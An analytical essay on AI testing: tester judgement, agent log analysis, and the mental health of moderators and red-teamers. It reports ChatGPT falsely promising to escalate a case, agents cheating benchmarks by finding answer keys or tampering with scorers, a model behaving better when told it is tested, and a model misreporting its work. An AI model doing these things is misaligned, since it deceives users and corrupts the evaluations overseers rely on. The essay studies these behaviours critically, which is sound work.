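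ChatGPT's false promises to escalate the conversation were convincing enough to make Adler doubt himself. He had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but he still asked the company whether it had added the ability. It hadn't. A labeller who knew less about the product might well have scored those messages as good ones, because the chatbot appeared to be getting help for a distressed user who had asked for it.

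Adler also looked at how OpenAI's support team responded to Brooks. Brooks wrote to them repeatedly, described the psychological harm in detail and included excerpts from the chats. Most of the replies were generic or missed the point, and some gave advice on personalisation settings. Nobody escalated the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. This is a problem for advocates of immersion, because the support team had some of the worst outputs in front of them, with an explanation from the user, and did not recognise them as such.

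Software did better when Adler ran some of OpenAI's classifiers over parts of the transcript. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (2025) reported that, in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. OpenAI had used this kind of tool before Brooks's trouble began, in an April study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), found automated classifiers imperfect but efficient for studying emotional use at scale.

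Unlike with HH, OpenAI had a measure of the problem in Brooks's case, but Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time, but if it was, nobody acted on the results.

A company would need to compare the percentages with those from ordinary conversations before basing a policy on them. Chatbots often agree with people, and if ordinary conversations also scored 85%, the classifier would flag almost everyone. Adler also chose what to measure after he knew the outcome, which tends to make a warning look clearer than it was.

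Still, a long conversation gives a classifier many replies to classify. If 30% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary chats showed unwavering agreement (an invented figure) and each reply were independent, a run of 200 would contain about 60 such replies and very rarely more than 80. At Brooks's rate, it would contain more than 170. Replies in one conversation are not independent, though, and someone using ChatGPT to write a novel about a misunderstood genius could produce a similar run. A person would therefore have to read part of each flagged conversation before acting on it. But she could have started in May with a list of conversations, whereas Adler started after the harm was done, with a transcript the victim had chosen to share.

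### When an agent's log changes its score

Evaluations of AI agents usually record only whether the agent passed or failed each task, so an agent that passed by finding the answer key gets the same score as one that solved the task.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), at a cost of about $40,000. The logs were far too long to read in full, so the researchers used language models to search 1,634 of them for behaviour that a person had described, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. In eight cases an agent had found the official answer online. Other agents had written plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks.

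Reading the logs also revealed differences between failures that received the same score. On a typical web benchmark, an agent that declines to answer scores zero, as does one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card. A company choosing between two agents with the same score would want to know which one used the wrong card.

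The most expensive problem the researchers found was in their own set-up. For a benchmark in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, they had used an agent program from the benchmark's official repository. They learned from the logs that the program's worked examples included real test questions, so they had to throw away results they had already paid for.

Reading can also show that a score is too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) returned to the airline benchmark with 13 models. The researchers counted a task as reliably solved if an agent would succeed five times out of five, and the average score on that measure was 20.8%. They then looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or on which better agents did relatively worse. AI judges compared the logs with the official answers, and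 the researchers checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

The doubled average does not by itself show that the 25 discarded tasks were broken. For the average to rise from 20.8% to 40.0%, those tasks must have averaged 2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%. Discarding any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would roughly double the score, even if the tasks were merely hard. The case for the higher figure therefore depends on the reading, and above all on the manual check. Another team had already found many of the same faults, which strengthens that case.

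The effect of reading logs was larger still when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended on what METR did with such attempts:

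| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A decision-maker who received only one of them would not have known how much it depended on a judgement about cheating.

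Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the set-up changed slightly. They are responding to people who argue that any success counts, and that an agent clever enough to find a shortcut has shown real ability. An agent that passes by finding a hidden answer file may be very capable, but its score is a poor guide to how it would do on a job that has no such file.

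Logs can also contain evidence of why an agent did something, because many include the model's written reasoning. METR (2025) found that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. METR's August 2026 inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found that their most common stated reason for joining in was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

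Publishing logs so that others can inspect them can expose answers to AI agents that later attempt the same tasks. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of AI search agents, describes an agent that found an online dataset and guessed that it might contain the puzzle it was working on. The dataset held logs from an earlier evaluation, including another agent's answer. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access to logs, which would reduce this risk.

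By late 2026 some models had very low measured rates of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking, which means fooling the scoring system instead of doing the job. Gray Swan found it in 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap is too large to be an accident, but a rate near zero can mean that a model rarely cheats, that it cheats in ways the grader misses, or that it behaves better when it detects a test. METR had written in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

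*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence that a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, behaves better when told it is being tested. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

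An automatic grader had marked some of Fable's runs as cheating. After skimming the logs, the researcher suspected a bug in the grader, because Fable's explanations of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right. Fable had misreported its solutions, and the numbers it claimed to have used were not the ones in its code. Much of an agent's log is the agent's own account of what it did, so a reader has to compare that account with the commands and files, which takes far longer than skimming.

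### How often testers are wrong

People remember HH because the testers were right about it. No AI company has published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

There are reasons to think testers often feel uneasy about new versions. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, points out that odd models are common. It can be very hard to work out what is off, and testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. If testers felt uneasy about half of all new versions, OpenAI could learn very little from their unease about HH, even though it was correct. Lambert also quotes a maxim of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right". Nobody has published data on how often that is true for AI testers.

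The table below gives two invented histories of a company that tested 60 versions of a model. Ten versions had a serious fault, and testers felt uneasy about twelve.

| | Faulty versions among the 12 that worried testers | Faulty versions among the 48 that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unease is informative | 8 (67%) | 2 (4%) |
| Unease is uninformative | 2 (17%) | 8 (17%) |

Both companies could truthfully describe a time when management ignored testers who had spotted a bad model, but only the first company should give its testers more say over launches.

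Even if the hit rate is low, delaying a version that worries testers can be right, because releasing a faulty version may do more harm than delaying a sound one. Let C be the harm from delaying a sound version and L the harm from releasing a faulty one. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is greater than C / (C + L). If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, that threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. In the second history, a version has a 17% chance of being faulty whether or not it worries testers. This is well above the threshold, so that company ought to delay every version, and its testers' feelings don't help it decide. A company therefore needs to know how often versions turn out to be faulty when testers are content as well as when they are uneasy.

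OpenAI once followed up an impression with a study. In 2024 it gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers said "thank you" to the chatbot more often, and when the testing ended they told it "I'll miss you". This prompted OpenAI's first research into how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, the work with MIT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* found that voice was associated with better well-being after accounting for length of use, and that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes. The testers' reactions were a good reason to study the voice but not to withdraw it.

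Outsiders rarely see follow-ups like this. A company writes a post-mortem when a launch goes wrong in public, but it has little reason to write one about a vibe check that delayed a good model for a week. A Santa Clara University piece on chatbot psychosis quotes Adler's broader complaint that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

Outsiders also cannot tell how OpenAI has used its testers' impressions since 2025. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged the model highly intelligent but reported that feedback had been mostly negative, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making its new models nice to work with. Testers may have objected before the launch and been overruled, which would count in favour of their judgement, or they may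 have liked the model, which would count against it.

Keeping such a record would not be difficult. Before the A/B results came in, each tester would note for every version whether she had a concern, what she expected to go wrong, how likely she thought it was, and which transcripts had prompted the concern. Instead of "it feels off", she would have to write something that could later be marked true or false, such as "it praises bad ideas more often than the last version". Testers would make an entry even if they had no concern. After a fixed period, perhaps three months, someone who had not seen the entries would judge whether each version had a serious fault. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, which is too few to learn much from, but its engineers built many candidates for the April update alone, and several testers could assess each one.

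The hardest entries to complete would be those for versions that the company held back. OpenAI learned that its testers were right about HH because it released HH to everyone. If it had listened to them, there would have been no public complaints, and some people at the company would probably have remembered the decision as overcautious because it blocked a popular model. To score the testers fairly, a company would have to keep examining the versions it rejected, either by building a test for the concern the testers raised or by letting a small group of informed volunteers use them.

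## What reviewing disturbing content does to moderators

Reading a queue of material about child abuse, torture and suicide might make a tester ill, though judging a chatbot's tone is unlikely to. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from content moderators, who have done this kind of work for longer and in far greater numbers than AI safety staff. Studies of moderators give good reason for concern, but their findings differ on how many become ill and how much of the damage comes from the material itself.

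### How other people's trauma can make a viewer ill

When something terrible happens to someone, the brain links the fear to whatever else was present, such as a place, a smell or a tone of voice. Those cues can later trigger the fear on their own, along with intrusive memories. People also learn fear by watching others get hurt. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who avoids a badly designed junction after seeing a serious crash there on television. Learning this way is useful because people don't have to be hurt themselves to recognize a danger. It also involves the amygdala, a brain region central to learning fear from direct danger.

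The things that remind moderators of disturbing content can be hard to avoid. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed 11 people from eight countries who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Images from work came back to them when they were near children or having sex with their partners. A couple began to avoid children, especially if a child might become upset. Avoidance brings relief, but it also keeps a person from learning that the reminder is harmless, so the fear can last.

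The interviewees also protected themselves by shutting down emotionally. One tried to think of the material as a TV series to analyse. Another felt a duty to stay with the child on the screen so the child would not be alone in the trauma. Moderators who felt this way watched more than the job required.

Repeated exposure to disturbing content at work can count as trauma under the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013. A diagnosis of PTSD requires a qualifying trauma, which can be "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events. One of the manual's examples is police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through screens or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work, so a moderator who watches beheading videos every week may have a qualifying trauma, but someone who watches them at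 home does not. The restriction is presumably there because news and films would otherwise give almost everyone a qualifying trauma, and because a viewer at home can stop watching.

Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event do not develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% do, and note that learning fear from others is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than direct physical danger. Moderators are unusual because they may review hundreds or thousands of items a day.

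### Clinical interviews with moderators

Gauthier and colleagues ran two studies funded by Microsoft, which they say had no role in the design or analysis. The first was an online survey of 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Their average age was 28, and most earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less. They spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had moderated child abuse content. On average, they reported 13 work-related intrusive memories in the previous two weeks.

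The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. All 45 filled in questionnaires and also had diagnostic interviews with trained clinical interviewers. Licensed psychologists reviewed the interviewers' ratings, and the researchers assessed the participants again three months later.

| | Moderators abroad (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
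|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, by clinical interview | Not assessed | 5.3% | 0% |

"Probable" means that a person scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire. Five of the 19 US moderators did so for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. A single diagnosis is far too little evidence to justify dividing the 25.9% for moderators abroad by five as well. From sampling error alone, the US rate of probable PTSD could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%, and the rate for the larger group abroad from about 19% to 33%.

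Gauthier and colleagues also write that about half of the moderators abroad met the criteria for likely PTSD. That figure, 47.8%, leaves out the 76 moderators who reported no qualifying trauma. Their other figure, 25.9%, counts the same 43 people as a share of all the moderators abroad, so it better shows how many are affected. Even that figure may include people whose trauma had nothing to do with work, because the questionnaire asked about their whole lives.

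The interviewers rated the US moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's, with an effect size of d = 1.50, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. The gap between the two averages was one and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen moderator would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 86% of the time.

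The moderators averaged only 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80, and the comparison group averaged 0.04. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they recorded just one such person in the comparison group. The 0.04 average would result if that person scored 1 and the other 25 were counted as zero. On the questionnaires, which covered trauma of any kind, the two groups' PTSD scores did not differ significantly. The interviews are good evidence that moderators have some trauma symptoms related to their work, but the 1.50 figure probably overstates how much worse off they are overall.

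The finding that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder is also based on small numbers. Three moderators had one and nobody in the comparison group did. If chance alone had decided which three of the 45 people were ill, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. The paper's discussion describes these cases as major depression, but according to its results they were mood disorders of any kind, and the groups did not differ in current major depression.

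The groups differed more in their histories. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 others. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so their depression may have begun before it. Three months later, the interviewers still rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as worse, but the differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer significant.

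Nearly a third of the comparison group had probable depression, and its members were more likely than the moderators to drink at hazardous levels. Gauthier and colleagues point out that customer support is itself stressful. Comparing moderators with people in calmer jobs might have shown a bigger difference.

### One questionnaire and many percentages

Articles about moderators report that anywhere from about a quarter to 93% of them are distressed. Much of that range comes from two surveys that used the same questionnaire, the CORE-10. It has ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. A higher total means more distress, and the percentage of moderators counted as distressed depends on the cutoff score.

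Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company that serves the entertainment industry. The table shows how the results for each sample change as the threshold rises. The first row and the 43.1% in the second are 100% minus the published shares.

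| What the percentage counts | Open survey (2024) | One company (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Any score above the "healthy" band | 93.1% | 75.6% |
| 11 or more, which separates clinical from non-clinical samples | 53.0% | 43.1% |
| 13 or more, associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Moderate-to-severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |

The 93% probably comes from the top row, because Spence and colleagues reported that only 6.9% of moderators scored in the healthy range. Anyone who writes that 93% of moderators are ill is including the 40% of the sample who scored above the healthy range but below the clinical cut-off.

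The 2025 figure for moderate to severe distress among moderators has been reported inconsistently. The paper's abstract gives it as "over a quarter", while the results section gives 24.4%, or 39 of 160 people. That difference is minor, but an earlier version of the abstract gave "over a third", perhaps because someone used the share at the depression cut-off instead. Middlesex University's press release *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) gives the share with low wellbeing as a third, when it was 28.8%. It also describes the distress as coming "from viewing toxic online material", which a single survey cannot establish.

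OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, repeats the figure "more than a quarter" and elsewhere states that 25–50% of reviewers score in ranges that indicate clinical depression or moderate-to-severe distress. The 25–50% range combines results from different samples, scored against different thresholds, so it is not a margin of error around a single rate.

The open survey found more distress than the company survey at every threshold. Moderators who were suffering may have been more eager to answer the open survey, a weakness Spence and DeMarco acknowledge in their earlier work. The company survey reached 80% of the workforce, so it is less prone to this problem. But the company's own staff sent out the link, which may have made some moderators cautious even though the survey was anonymous. Only 29% of its moderators saw something distressing every day, so the work may also have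 been milder than on a large social network.

Spence and DeMarco cite a study of students, the nearest thing to a baseline, in which 17.2% scored in the moderate-to-severe range of the same questionnaire. The share in that range was about seven percentage points higher among the company's moderators and about 17 points higher in the open survey. The company's moderators differed more from adults in general, averaging 10.7 on the CORE-10 compared with 4.7.

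Police officers who investigate child sexual abuse material do work more like that of moderators. Spence and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of these officers scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety, about half the rate they found among moderators. They suggest that moderators may fare worse because they see far more traumatic material. Differences in how the two groups are recruited could also explain some of the gap.

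*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of African moderators, found the highest rates of serious distress. Its 134 valid responses came from people who had mostly worked for contractors to Meta, Facebook's parent company, or to TikTok. On the CORE-10, a distress questionnaire, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The rate was 78% for Meta's moderators and 47% for TikTok's. This gap doesn't show that Meta's work is more harmful, because all the Meta respondents had left their jobs, while more than half of the TikTok respondents were still employed.

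These percentages are not rates of diagnosed illness. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) distinguish measures that help a clinician diagnose one person from measures that help researchers understand an occupation. They reviewed 143 papers that tested such measures in related jobs and found serious gaps in the evidence from regions where much content review takes place. A cut-off score that works well in one country may identify too many or too few people as likely to be ill in another.

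### The dispute over dose

If the material itself makes moderators ill, those who see more of it should be worse off. Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month. Spence and DeMarco found the same at the entertainment company. They estimated average distress scores of 16.9 for moderators exposed daily, 12.7 for those exposed weekly or monthly, and 12.3 for those exposed less often.

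Moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with very little, and only the daily group differed clearly. This looks more like a step than the reported dose-response effect. If exposure is the cause, an employer would gain much more by moving someone from daily to weekly exposure than by reducing it further.

Gauthier and colleagues measured exposure in hours per day and found no significant link with PTSD or depression in either sample. They suggest that the range of hours was too narrow, because most people spent about four hours or less on distressing material and employers may have capped the time. This explains only part of the result, since hours did vary. In the sample abroad, the average was three hours a day, with a standard deviation of about two.

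The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect. Among moderators abroad who had a qualifying trauma, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). At the top of that interval, four extra hours a day would add almost eight points, on a scale where the cutoff for probable PTSD is 27.5.

The two teams may disagree less than they seem to. Spence and her colleagues asked how often people saw something distressing, while Gauthier and colleagues asked how long they spent on it. Everyone who qualified as a moderator for Gauthier's studies did at least six hours of such work a week, so hardly anyone in those samples could have been like the moderators in Spence's study who saw something upsetting a few times a year. Regular exposure could be worse than rare exposure even if an extra hour makes little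 difference to people who already see such material regularly.

Asking moderators how often they see distressing things also has a problem. Spence and colleagues defined "distressing" as something the average person might find upsetting, but each moderator still has to judge what that includes. A moderator who is already anxious may find more of the same queue upsetting, or remember more of it, in which case her anxiety would raise the exposure she reports.

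Both teams also studied working conditions. In the open survey, moderators had less distress if they talked to colleagues about difficult material and received feedback on how their work helped users, and more distress if they felt bad about taking breaks. When Spence and colleagues added these three factors to their model, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant. They concluded that supportive colleagues and feedback protect moderators from the material's effects.

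Supportive colleagues may protect moderators, but the model doesn't show that they do. To test this, the researchers would need to check whether exposure does less harm to moderators with supportive colleagues than to those without them. The link between exposure and distress could also have faded because the people with daily exposure tended to work in worse places. Feeling bad about breaks could even be a symptom of distress, as Spence and colleagues acknowledge.

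In both samples, Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among moderators who thought their workplace cared little about wellness. These moderators did not have significantly more PTSD, and none of the workplace measures predicted depression or PTSD three months later. The researchers write in the abstract that their findings "strongly implicate organizational context", but the follow-up results do not support so strong a claim.

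The strongest predictor was negative thinking, such as "I'm a failure". Part of this result is almost circular, because feeling like a failure is a symptom of depression, so people who report such thoughts would tend to have high depression scores in any job. Ongoing stress and avoidant coping, which includes drinking and giving up on dealing with a problem, were also associated with worse symptoms. Negative thinking and avoidant coping predicted both PTSD and depression three months later, but the models do not appear to adjust for how ill people were at the start, so this may only reflect people who were already ill and had not recovered.

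Most of this evidence is cross-sectional. Researchers questioned each person once, so the results can show that two things go together but not which came first. *Content moderator coping strategies*, another survey by Spence's group, found that moderators who smoked and drank more had more symptoms. The smoking and drinking may have worsened their symptoms, or they may have smoked and drunk more because they felt bad.

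Such surveys also miss people who have left. Suppose 100 people start work as moderators, 30 become ill, and 20 of those 30 resign. A survey of the 80 who remain would find ten ill people, or 12.5%, although the job had harmed 30% of those who started. In the African survey, former moderators were significantly more distressed than current ones, which suggests that leaving them out matters. The best design would assess people before their first shift and follow them after they leave, which none of these studies did.

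The 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed described pressures that have little to do with images. Migrant workers worried about expired work permits. Others complained of poor pay, toxic workplaces and wellness programmes that did not help. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that performance bonuses can make up to a quarter of a moderator's total pay. A Colombian moderator for TikTok said, "you have to just work like a computer". Such conditions could make anyone unhappy, so researchers who measure only exposure to disturbing material may blame it for harm caused by working conditions.

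### Whether making decisions adds to the harm

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign participants to tasks. Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation*, tested one plausible source of harm. Moderators have to think about what an image means to classify it, which might strengthen their memory of it.

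In the first experiment, 222 people viewed negative images. Some judged each image's content, as a moderator would, and the rest judged its composition. The people who judged content had fewer intrusive memories of the images afterwards, and found those memories less unwanted and less intense. This was the opposite of what the theory predicts. The second experiment repeated the comparison with 225 people and found no difference.

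The third experiment, with 221 people, compared judging content with only looking at it. The two groups had similar intrusions and anxiety, but mood worsened more among those who only looked. Together, the results suggest that judging the content does not add to the harm of seeing it, and hint that having a task may help a little.

These experiments cannot reproduce a moderator's working life. A participant who misjudges an image presumably loses nothing, whereas a moderator may lose a bonus or leave a child's abuse online. They also measured intrusions, anxiety and mood, not the effects of years in the job. Still, they give overseers one reason not to worry about asking reviewers to judge each item carefully. Overseers would need to worry instead about the number of items and the pressure to get through them.

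### In court and in the press

Courts and companies have had to act before the research was settled. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators who had developed PTSD on the job. Moderators have also sued Microsoft. A settlement does not establish what caused anyone's illness, but Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental health condition was due to work.

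They add that the risk of such cases gives companies a reason to keep their own research on moderators private. If so, the people with the best data on who became ill, and after how much exposure, are among the least likely to publish it.

A medical report that became public in December 2024 described more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya with severe PTSD. The diagnoses were part of litigation over their work. They are stronger evidence of individual illness than questionnaire scores, but they don't give a rate for moderators in general, because people who sue over their health are more likely than their colleagues to be ill. In a March 2026 paper, Abdelkadir and colleagues describe African moderators' legal action against platforms and contractors as ongoing.

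The closest link between this history and AI is Sama, which supplied moderators to Facebook before its Kenyan workers labelled text for ChatGPT's filter. The text included descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Public evidence about the labellers' health comes mainly from journalists' interviews, which suggest that text alone can do serious harm. The interviews cannot show how many workers were harmed, or how much of the harm came from the text rather than from low pay and other working conditions.

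### From moderators to AI safety staff

*AURA*, a Microsoft Research study (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), treats content moderation, data labelling and red-teaming as one kind of work. Gauthier and colleagues warn that similar risks could emerge in red-teaming, though they studied only moderators and, for comparison, data labellers and support workers. How far the findings apply to another job depends on what that job involves.

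Gonzalez and Matias cite daily quotas for moderators of 100 to 1,000 items, and one platform that expected them to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each. Someone who investigates a chatbot's conversations may read far fewer items but spend an hour reading one suicidal user's messages. None of the moderator studies compares many brief exposures with a few long ones, so we can't tell from them which is worse. The evidence is more reassuring for safety staff who see distressing material once a week, because the weekly group at the entertainment company did about as well as people who rarely saw any.

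Much of what chatbot reviewers see is text. Some of the moderators whom Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed found text more disturbing than images, although reading about an assault seems likely to be easier than watching one. In the survey abroad, trauma-exposed moderators who tended to think in pictures had worse PTSD symptoms, and such people may also picture what they read. A reviewer may take comfort from knowing that an AI system invented a scene, but she can't when the disturbing part of a transcript is what the user wrote about his own life.

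Many safety researchers earn far more than outsourced moderators, but high pay alone doesn't seem to be enough protection. More than half of the US moderators in Gauthier's study earned at least $90,000, yet their rate of probable depression was close to the rate abroad. With only 19 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from higher pay. Contractors who rate chatbot replies may have more in common with moderators than with the salaried researchers who use their ratings, particularly if the contractors' pay depends on speed.

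Safety staff may also have more control over their work than moderators, who often cannot skip an item, however graphic. Gonzalez and Matias define content review partly by the reviewer's inability to step in and help, but OpenAI's reviewers can ban a user or escalate a case that may then go to the police. This could make the material easier to bear, but a reviewer who decides against escalating a threat and later reads about a shooting may suffer moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow from failing to prevent what one believes is wrong.

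A sense of purpose may explain why some people cope well with terrible material. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues cite a survey in which police officers who investigated online child exploitation had higher wellbeing than adults in general. An officer may see a case end in an arrest, while a moderator usually never learns what happened to the child. AI safety staff could get a similar sense of purpose if their company told them when a harmful output they found had led to a change in the model. The company would also have to make such changes, but OpenAI released HH to everyone after its testers had said it felt off.

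## What changes when testers draw out the harmful outputs themselves

Unlike content moderators, who judge material that other people have posted, red-teamers have to get an AI system to produce the material before they can judge it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a tester plays someone who might misuse the system, such as a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist. The tester thinks of a harm this person might want to cause, tries to get the system to help, assesses the output, documents the result and starts again. Sometimes the role is innocent, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

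Preparing for a session can be as unpleasant as the session itself. One red-teamer suggested a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." To test for hate speech, a tester may first have to learn how members of a hate group talk to each other.

Testers' conditions vary a great deal. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, and found engagements that lasted from half an hour to two weeks. At the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to provoke harmful outputs from large language models. Volunteers can refuse a topic, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be able to.

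### From soldiers to chatbots

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teamers may suffer in ways that observers do not, including moral injury. They reason that moderators mostly observe harmful material, while red-teamers actively help create it. Taking part in harm is linked to worse mental health than witnessing it, and people react with stress even to harm they know is simulated.

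The claim about active participation fits some testers better than others. A tester who invents a character and steers a long conversation is clearly taking part, but some red-teamers in AURA, the Microsoft Research study, worked from a prepared list of prompts. One found the list reassuring because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". That remark supports Pendse and colleagues, since it suggests that it matters to testers whether they wrote the prompts themselves.

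The evidence cited for the claim that participation is worse than witnessing comes from several studies of American veterans. Those who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had been exposed to. This is the right comparison, but researchers can't randomly assign soldiers to kill. Soldiers are often in great danger when they kill someone, and a general measure of exposure to violence may not capture that danger.

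Pendse and colleagues also cite slaughterhouse workers, who have symptoms of PTSD and higher rates of depression and anxiety. That evidence is weaker on this point because people who kill animals also watch them die, and comparing them with people in other jobs cannot separate the effect of killing from the effect of watching.

The larger difficulty with comparing red-teamers to soldiers and slaughterhouse workers is that a red-teamer hasn't killed or hurt anyone, and if her work goes well, fewer people will come to harm. Pendse and colleagues offer two theories of why taking part might cause lasting distress. One is moral injury, which can follow from doing something wrong or from failing to prevent it. The other is that distress comes from a gap between who someone is and who they think they ought to be.

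Under both theories, whether a tester suffers depends heavily on how she sees what she did. A tester who regards a racist answer as a fault she has caught has little to feel guilty about, but one who feels that she spent the day thinking like a racist may have much more. The theories therefore predict that some testers will suffer and others won't. Moral injury also distinguishes red-teamers from moderators less clearly than the argument requires, because its definition includes witnessing wrongdoing as well as committing it.

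The evidence on simulated harm comes from a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In Milgram's original, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. Mel Slater and colleagues replaced the learner with a virtual woman. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. They showed stress even when they communicated with her only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

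Slater's experiment is good evidence that mistreating a program can upset people, but stress during an experiment is not an illness, and people also feel it during horror films. Slater's participants were also hurting the character in front of them, whereas a red-teamer more often asks the system to help her hurt somebody else, who may never appear on the screen. Nobody knows whether this difference makes the work easier or harder to bear.

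Pendse and colleagues open with Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 about their own red-teaming. Selinger and Leong expected to remember one image of a severed head's "dead face" for far too long. A moderator could say the same of an image someone else had posted, so the example shows that red-teaming can be distressing, but not that drawing out the image themselves made it more so.

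The argument also starts from too high a baseline rate of distress, because Pendse and colleagues count every moderator who scored above the healthy range in Spence's open survey as moderately to severely distressed.

### Feeling worse after doing well

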